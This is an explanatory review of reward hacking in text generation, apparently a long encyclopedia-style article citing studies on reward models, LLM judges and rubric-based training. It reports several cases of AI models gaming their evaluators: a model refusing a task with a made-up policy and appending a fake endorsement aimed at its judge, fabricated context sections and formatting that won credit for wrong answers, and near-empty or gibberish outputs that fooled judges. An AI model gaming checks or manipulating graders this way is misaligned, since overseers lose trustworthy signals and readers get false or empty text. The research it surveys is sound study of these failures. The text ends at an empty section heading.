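# Reward Hacking of Automated Evaluators by Generated Text, and Its Effects on Human Readers

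## What an automated evaluator is and how text comes to be written for it

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or ranks text in place of a human reader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores from such a program. After training, the model refused a request for a 350-word essay on personal habits, citing a platform policy that did not exist. A much larger model, acting as judge, gave the refusal 9 on a scale from 0 to 9.

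Automated evaluators now grade much generated text before any person sees it, during training and on benchmarks, and after release in search and screening systems. Text that scores well can still be empty, hard to read or false. How often that happens depends on what the evaluator measures and how hard someone has optimized for a high score.

### Kinds of evaluator

Early automated evaluators of generated text counted words. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with one written by a person. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces how evaluation developed from these counts to present practice. He argues that reward models, which guide training, and metrics, which measure a finished model, do the same job. Both take in a text and score its quality. The two research fields seldom cite each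 other, and he says they have run into the same pitfalls separately.

A reward model learns from preference data to give a text a numerical score. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have annotators mark the better one in each pair, and train the model to score the preferred answers higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If texts a and b score r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). A gap of one point corresponds to about 73%, and a gap of three to about 95%. Only the gaps are meaningful, so a score of 6 does not by itself show whether a text is good.

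A judge model, or LLM judge, is a language model that grades or compares texts, usually following written instructions. It receives the text, some criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and it can return an explanation with its verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging (one text at a time), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (a ranking of many). These formats can produce conflicting results, as when a judge gives one text a 5 and another a 4 but picks the second in a pairwise comparison. A judge may also rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

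Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each criterion has a weight and the judge answers yes or no to each. A negative weight marks a fault, and a text earns that number of points by avoiding it. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. For example, a rubric for a medical question might put 5 points on naming a drug interaction, 3 on recommending a blood test and −2 on giving a wrong dose. An answer that names the interaction and avoids the wrong dose, but leaves out the test, gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, regardless of its length.

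Answer checkers are simpler and need no language model. They compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call training on these results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When correct answers can take too many forms for a fixed rule, developers often use a judge model instead, which introduces the judge's errors.

### Why developers use them

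One reason to automate grading is the cost of human raters. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of having an expert oncologist label model outputs at up to $500 an hour. Ordinary raters cost far less, but training needs many more judgments than people can cheaply provide. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run needed at least 1.2 million gradings. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, paid their human essay raters $25 an hour. At that rate, and at five minutes a text, having people grade a single run would take about 100,000 hours and cost about $2.5 million.

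The other reason is that most writing has no answer to check. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) lists clinical advice, scientific exposition and creative writing among the tasks that no rule-based checker can grade, and describes rubric-based training as increasingly the default for them. However, such training depends strongly on the quality of whatever applies the rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

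*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the large Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases to evaluate tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and dropped the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. Instead, the network being trained also grades outputs, and it learns to write and grade together from a small set of human labels. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust. However, because the same network does both, its grades could reflect the same mistakes about good writing as its outputs.

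Even without that overlap, judges' verdicts are known to shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of the texts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines still either treat these verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones only where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. It keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

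### How text comes to fit a score

Reinforcement learning is the most powerful route. The model in training is called the policy, and training repeats a loop of four steps:

1. The policy writes several texts in response to one prompt. Liu and colleagues used eight.
2. The evaluator gives each text a score.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the others in the group.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that texts like the better-scoring ones become more probable and texts like the worse-scoring ones less so.

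A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the texts by subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven texts score 4 and the eighth scores 9, the mean is about 4.6. The eighth text gets a value of roughly +2.5 and each of the others −0.35, and the update pushes the policy towards the eighth. The update is the same whether that text scored 9 because it was a better essay or because it contained a phrase that caused the judge to misgrade it. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy's output moves away from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

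Text can also come to fit an evaluator without any change to the model. In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n texts, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. In repeated revision, a model repeatedly rewrites a text in response to an evaluator's scores. Pan and colleagues tried this with 23 personal essays from college applications. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, and wrote comments. A second instance rewrote the essay, and the two went through five rounds. Three human raters per essay, all with a background in the humanities, then graded every version by the same rubric.

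The judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. Conventions was the only criterion on which both kept rising. The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it graded each essay without the record of earlier rounds. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, so their shared history seems to have been part of the cause. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising by the end. Since the same model was both writer and judge in every trial, the experiment cannot show how much a judge from another model family would have helped.

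People also tailor text to evaluators. An applicant who learns that software ranks applications may rewrite theirs to rank higher, as a website owner may rewrite pages for a search engine. These writers seldom see their scores, so they rely on advice, guesses and past results. They also don't control the evaluator, whereas a developer who notices a policy exploiting a judge can replace the judge.

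### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means gaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. For a prompt x and a text y, r\*(x, y) is the quality the developer wants and r̃(x, y) is the proxy score that training raises. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes texts with a high r̃ more probable and lowers r\* in the process. Pan and colleagues use a looser test, a significant divergence between the judge's scores and human scores, which also covers cases where the score rises but quality stays the same. For readers, text that got worse is quite different from text that failed to improve, so it matters which a study found.

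The principle is older than language models. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." came later.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reported a clear case of reward hacking in text generation. It compared several ways of training a model to summarise news articles. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone produced the highest scores on two versions of ROUGE. Human evaluators then read summaries of 100 articles without knowing which model had written each one, and they rated the ROUGE-only model's summaries the least readable. Many of those summaries ended in short, broken-off sentences. A model that combined the ROUGE reward with ordinary training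 on human-written summaries was rated highest for both readability and relevance.

Neither reward hacking nor Goodhart's law requires the model to intend anything. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from two conditions. The policy has to produce a pattern at least occasionally, and the judge has to reward it. For example, some judges accept a lone opening brace as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and a policy trained on such a judge's verdicts can end up printing braces. The policy first produces a brace through random sampling. The judge gives it a high score, the update makes it more likely, and further rounds of training reinforce it. In their own experiments, Lyu and colleagues had to plant such patterns in the policy beforehand because it hardly ever produced them unprompted. Some models reason about what their grader will reward, but a high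 score for a bad text is not evidence of such reasoning.

### How a high score can fail a reader

Text can score highly and still fail its reader for three reasons. The evaluator may overvalue some feature, the text may manipulate the evaluator, or the evaluator may not measure what the reader needs.

Evaluators can overvalue features that only sometimes accompany good writing, such as length, a confident tone or tidy formatting. Rubrics are prone to this because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that a text meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. As training on these rubrics continued, the answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including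 more false ones.

Manipulation affects the grading itself. After each refusal, Liu and colleagues' model added a passage, formatted as if someone else had written it, that declared the refusal correct. Such a passage serves only to raise the score and does nothing for the person who asked for an essay. The lone brace also raises a weak judge's score, but it does so by accident and contains no message.

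An evaluator can also be accurate but check only one property of a text. A program that compares final answers gives the same result for a clear solution and an unreadable one. Training then does nothing to keep the text clear, and other pressures can make it less clear. In one experiment, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) added a length penalty to reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the models left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time and still succeeded at their task. Human speakers vary this choice with context. The paper speculates that rewards of this kind could also lead to text that people find harder to follow.

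Real cases often mix these failures, and a better judge fixes only some of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as a strong one. But training with the strong judge still made answers less concise and less factually correct than the original model's, as judged by other models, because the rubrics put so little weight on either quality. Wang and colleagues sort cases differently, by what the model exploits: surface features, shortcuts that skip the real work, the evaluator, or the surrounding computer environment. A model that edits its own test files falls into the last group, where hacking can do damage even if no one reads the model's output.

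Effects on readers need to be measured separately. Many experiments treat a lower score from a second model as a sign that the text got worse, but that score shows only that two programs disagree. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the strong judge, a panel of three leading models favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% without it. The panel had matched human experts reasonably well on single criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that it may share failures with the judges under study. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the larger model served as the gold-standard judge, standing in for true quality, and it gave the fabricated refusals top marks. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs.

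People's ratings of the essays and news summaries are stronger evidence because the raters read the texts. But a rating records only an opinion of a text. A researcher has to test readers to learn whether they understood the text or came to believe something false.

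## Why a rising score stops tracking quality

The proxy score U equals V + X, where V is the quality that readers care about and X is the evaluator's error. Developers see only U, so when they keep the highest-scoring texts, they select partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score.

Suppose a developer generates 100 texts for one prompt and keeps the top scorer. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of the 100 scores will then average about 3.5. The expected quality of a text with score u is

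E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Quality and error have equal variance here, so half of the surplus is error. The winning text has an expected quality of about 1.8, while a perfect evaluator would have picked one at about 2.5. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the surplus would come from quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it doesn't explain why quality can fall as the score rises. Under these assumptions the score exaggerates quality, but quality still rises whenever the score does. For quality to fall, the errors must be more extreme than a normal distribution allows, or they must depend on what the text contains.

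### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. If scoring errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from one enormous error, and the text's quality is ordinary.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this, assuming that quality and error are independent and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail. If only texts above some score are accepted, their average quality falls back to that of unselected texts as the threshold rises. With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on quality, the average quality of accepted texts keeps rising with the threshold.

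Developers often use a KL penalty to limit reward model errors, because it keeps the policy close to the original model, where the reward model should be most accurate. But KL divergence depends on the whole distribution of outputs, so a rare and extreme change can add very little to it. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a text by more than t points is 1/t³. The original model then produces an error above 100 once in a million texts. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its texts, and otherwise writes as before, gains about 1.5 points of average score at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 in 0.01% of its texts gains the same 1.5 points at a KL divergence of about 0.002. As the errors become rarer and larger in this way, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in score stays the same, and the texts are no better. If the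 errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same two changes would require KL divergences of about 50 and 5,000.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which would leave room for real improvement. They also tested two open reward models on random and generated text, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

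If light tails and independence between error and quality together guarantee that quality rises with the score, and reward models have light tails, then independence is the assumption likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that earn undeserved reward also make a text worse. They show that the guarantee can fail even when an evaluator's errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, errors occur only on middling texts, so the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling texts with large errors, and stricter selection stops improving quality.

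### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the decline using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold-standard judge, because human ratings would have cost too much. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of outputs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised texts against each small model, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing.

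They describe both curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

- For best-of-n selection, true quality is d(a − b·d).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(a − b·log d).

Here a sets the initial gain and b sets how fast the gain erodes. The researchers fitted both to their results for each method. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for reward models of every size, and only b varied. The formula uses the square root of KL divergence, d, because moving a normal distribution up by s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2. If the reward model had no error, quality could therefore rise in a straight line with d.

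In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The table below applies the formula with invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

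Quality peaks at d = a/2b, which is near n = 148 in this case. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10,000 texts per prompt ends up with slightly worse text than one who keeps the highest-scoring of ten, and uses a thousand times as much compute to generate it. The decline doesn't show up in the proxy score, because the best of 10,000 scores is always at least as high as the best of any ten among them.

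Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality declined more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

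The KL penalty did not help much in this set-up. It slowed the policy down and had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute most of the decline to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They also expected their curves not to hold for models that can manipulate an evaluator, which the model of Liu and colleagues later did.

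The same shape appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs in one step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to the rate at which GPT-4 preferred such a policy's outputs to existing ones. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the data do not show which of the two equations is right.

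*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. More optimisation therefore helps until K reaches about log M. Past that point, the policy has already used what the data can show about quality, and optimising further risks overoptimisation.

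They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As the amount of preference data, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed √log M closely, and the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. More preference data therefore delays the decline, but a modest improvement requires far more data. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model rather than people as the standard of quality.

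### Summaries that people rated

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same rise and fall in human judgments. The researchers trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then optimised policies to varying degrees against one early reward model and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

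The over-optimised summaries keep the rough gist of each post but are strange to read. One, of a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of unrelated posts reuse the misspelled verb "postponees", describe something as "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and end with pleas for help. The policy that produced these samples had a KL divergence of 250, compared with about 10 for best-of-60,000.

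A later test by Stiennon and colleagues may help explain the begging. They took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, while one with 6.7 billion usually scored the original higher. Training a policy on the smaller model's scores would therefore have tended to reward it for ending every summary with a plea.

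Reward models can still be useful. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

The experiment also shows a metric becoming less accurate at predicting human choices as the texts improve. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with human choices 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The larger reward model's agreement also fell, from 70% to 62%. But people agreed with each other less on the later pairs too (60%, down from 71%), so part of the drop probably came from the choices being harder.

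### Where the errors come from

The reward model's error was tied to a feature of the text that the policy could reproduce repeatedly. Random noise would not have produced the same plea for help on post after post. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such errors to three sources in reward models' training data.

**Mistakes by annotators.** To control labelling mistakes exactly, Pang and colleagues treated completing a Sudoku grid as a writing task. They built a training set of a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Five hundred of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The resulting reward model was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in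 7. The average reward passed 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, mistakes included, produced a valid grid 74.7% of the time.

A policy can exploit accidental patterns even in good training data. Expert translators who marked errors in machine translations from Chinese almost never marked an ellipsis as wrong. A policy trained on a reward model built from those marks put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words but was nearly always marked correct. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus, where the reference translation said that they had reported it.

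A reward model can give high scores to bad text of a kind that was rare or missing in its training data. One reward model scored whether a summary was faithful to several news articles, and its shortest training example was seven tokens long. More than 90% of the summaries from the policy trained on it were one or two tokens long, or empty. Such summaries contain nothing false, and the training data had no examples that short to mark them as unacceptable. In a separate translation experiment, the reward model's training data contained very little repetitive text. The model gave long translations full of repeated phrases an average score of 42.7, and those with little repetition 42.3. Repetition grew during training as the reward rose, even under a strong KL penalty.

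Pang and colleagues checked the grids by rule and examined the other outputs with automatic measures and by reading examples. They did not collect reader ratings, but these are hardly needed to recognise a two-word summary or an invalid Sudoku as a failure. The Sudoku result matters most for anyone who builds an evaluator. High accuracy on held-out data is little evidence that an evaluator is safe to optimise against, because the flaw is as rare in the held-out data as in the training data, but the policy can learn to produce it routinely.

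### Revision without training

In the college-essay experiment of Pan and colleagues, the writer's weights never changed, so no policy update could have amplified an error. The judge's scores still diverged from the human scores. On depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. Each model revised every essay under all four combinations, and no rater saw more than one draft from the same run of revisions. With GPT-3.5, the gap appeared when both roles saw one earlier round and widened when both saw three. There was no significant gap when one role saw one round and the other saw three, even though they had more context in total than when both saw one. Seeing the same amount of history therefore mattered more than how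 much they saw. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes the essay worse and the judge approves the change.

One example, a student's account of leading a speaking team, shows that the judge, GPT-3.5, rewarded changes that added little detail or depth. It first gave the essay 5 for details. The first revision reworded sentences but added no new events, and the details score rose to 8. The next revision mainly changed the opening and added two general sentences about leadership and trust at the end, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The writer then returned the essay practically unchanged, and the judge lowered details from 9 to 7 and depth from 9 to 8. These drops on nearly identical text are as large as many of the apparent improvements.

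Scores from judges newer than GPT-3.5 can also be poor guides to revision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web-page code. The same model then scored each result from 0 to 100, listed errors and revised its work seven times. Kim compared every version with the correct table, which the model never saw, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

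On 476 tables from financial reports, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the seven revisions. Some later versions were better than the first, and always picking the best one would have added 0.019. Picking the version the judge scored highest gave lower accuracy than keeping the first, however Kim broke ties. On 272 tables from other documents, the judge recovered between 20% and 28% of the possible gain. It gave equal scores to 49% of the pairs of differing versions in the financial set and 38% in the other. Judges from other model families did not reliably beat a random choice either.

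When Kim removed the judge's comments on 99 tables and left only a general instruction to improve the previous version, the average loss was the same, so bad advice from the judge was not the main cause of the decline. The instruction itself led the model to rewrite tables that were already right. In some cases the model turned a section label into a merged heading, which may look sensible but departs from the benchmark's format. Kim did not ask people to rate the tables, so some of the measured losses may not have bothered a reader.

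The formula at the start of this section helps explain such results. The gain from selection depends on how much the candidates differ in quality compared with the size of the judge's errors. Eight versions of the same table differ very little, so even modest errors can decide which one wins. A judge can therefore rank outputs from many different tasks fairly well and still be unable to choose between drafts for a single task. Kim cites an experiment by Eddie Landesberg in which a judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with quality, but choosing by those scores captured only 21% of the possible improvement. Comparing candidates in pairs raised that to 61%, though it did not help with Kim's tables.

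In a smaller trial on 100 tables, Kim replaced the model that wrote the tables with five others. The model with the weakest first attempts gained about 0.09 from revision, and choosing among its versions by judge score beat choosing at random. A strong model, whose first attempts left little to fix, lost about 0.06.

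## Formatting, fabricated context and messages aimed at the judge

Formatting is one of the easiest features of a text for a policy to change, and many evaluators reward it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested four reward models and three commercial judge models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down again. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were unlikely to explain a preference for one of them.

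The evaluators chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the evaluators contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For the reward models, lists caused the least disagreement, about 15%, because people usually liked the lists too. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

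Part of the bias probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, annotators picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. A reward model can learn to prefer structure more consistently than the annotators did. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, disagreement with people fell only to 32.5%.

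### Headers and invented context

A preference for lists does readers little harm as long as the answers are right. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a training run in which formatting earned credit for wrong answers. Su found this by accident while training four small models on four mixtures of rewards. One mixture used only HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o comparing each answer to the correct one. GPT-4o also graded the models on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, used only for testing.

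The run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone looked normal for about 400 steps, but within the next few hundred its SimpleQA score rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs did this. Su then searched 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Five repeat gradings of the trained model's answers all gave between 32% and 34%, so the judge was making much the same mistakes each time. Su doesn't explain why the judged score in this sample is so far below the peak of the training curve.

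On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a fabricated "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The policy's answers were also longer and had more bullet points and bold text.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to existing answers without changing their content, and then graded them again. A second version of the test used GPT-5 instead.

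| Answers | Original score | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA-only model, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA-only model, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting more than tripled the untrained model's score on SimpleQA. The trained model already used such formatting, and reformatting lowered its score in three of the four tests. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did the reformatting, and either could have corrected answers in the process, since both store far more facts than a model with 4 billion parameters. Su reports no check of the reformatted answers against the reference. Formatting also doesn't seem to account for the whole effect, since it raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score to 20% at most, while the trained model scored 31.3%.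 The invented context may explain some of the difference.

Su has since replaced the grading prompt, which was long and full of worked examples, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether two answers mean the same thing. Many later runs have produced no further cases. But 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had no cases either, so it is hard to know how much the new one helped.

### Why some runs find a weakness and others don't

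Lyu and colleagues suggest why a judge's weakness may show up in only a few runs. They define a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only 6. By this account, a judge's tendency to wrongly accept text with headers matters only if the policy already writes headers sometimes.

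Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because of how GRPO weights rewards. When only one text in a group of eight is rewarded, that reward counts more than four times as much in the update as each reward does when six are rewarded. GRPO therefore reinforces tricks most strongly on questions that the policy usually gets wrong. HotpotQA was hard for Qwen3-4B, which started out with about a quarter of its answers marked correct.

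Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave judges known biases. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy, another 4-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned to exploit a feature sooner when that feature tended to accompany good answers early in training.

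The format bonus was the hardest to exploit. The policy never learned to get it on medical questions, and on general instructions it learned more slowly than with the other features. When asked directly for the format, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger model would probably have less trouble. The policy that did learn the format became worse at following instructions, and its benchmark score fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3.

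### Judges without a reference answer

In Su's experiment, GPT-4o accepted wrong answers even though it was given the correct answer. A judge that is given only the question and the answer to be graded has less information. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems with such judges. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for a half-billion-parameter policy's test answers rose from 68% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

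The answers that fooled the larger judge could be fluent and nearly right. One worked through a problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly improve the half-billion-parameter policy either, so the judge can't be the only reason that policy made no progress. The same reward raised the accuracy of a policy three times larger by about five points, and none of the judges produced a comparable gain.

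Adding more judges only partly solves the problem, because their mistakes overlap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts in a setting that discouraged them from reasoning. Their pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

### Empty and unreadable text with high scores

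Some judges even accept answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The answers from the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, but the 72-billion-parameter judge kept marking them correct. The researchers then gave judges ten near-empty responses, such as isolated punctuation marks and stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, along with the correct answers for comparison. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%.

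Targeted training largely fixes this weakness. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers off after the first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to the training data. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses. More recent judges vary. Of the seven that Lyu and colleagues examined, a small model built for checking answers rejected such responses almost every time, and a general model released in 2026 was vulnerable to essentially one of 14 patterns. Others still accepted several of the patterns on more than half of the problems.

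Reward models have blind spots of the same kind for longer text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for them by training a policy to attack three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. The attacking policy earned

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is a weight greater than 1. T(x) is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt x. The policy therefore received the highest reward for texts with an above-average R₁ and a very low R₂.

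Each target model had a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Four people compared these texts with ordinary answers, without knowing which method had produced them, and judged the high-scoring text worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models respectively.

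Judge models were less dependable than human raters. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24% of the attacks with gibberish, while human raters confirmed 83%. An experiment that used this judge as its only standard of quality would have missed most of these attacks.

These texts came from a policy that Bukharin and colleagues built to find flaws. The researchers also trained policies in the usual way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. People confirmed only about 18% to 24% of those outputs as successful attacks. In a related test, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model can therefore have extreme flaws that ordinary training doesn't expose. This comparison doesn't support the warning in Promptfoo's *Generative Reward Hacking*, a catalogue entry based on their paper, that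 ordinary training will converge on text like that from the flaw-finding policy.

### Claims of success in place of an answer

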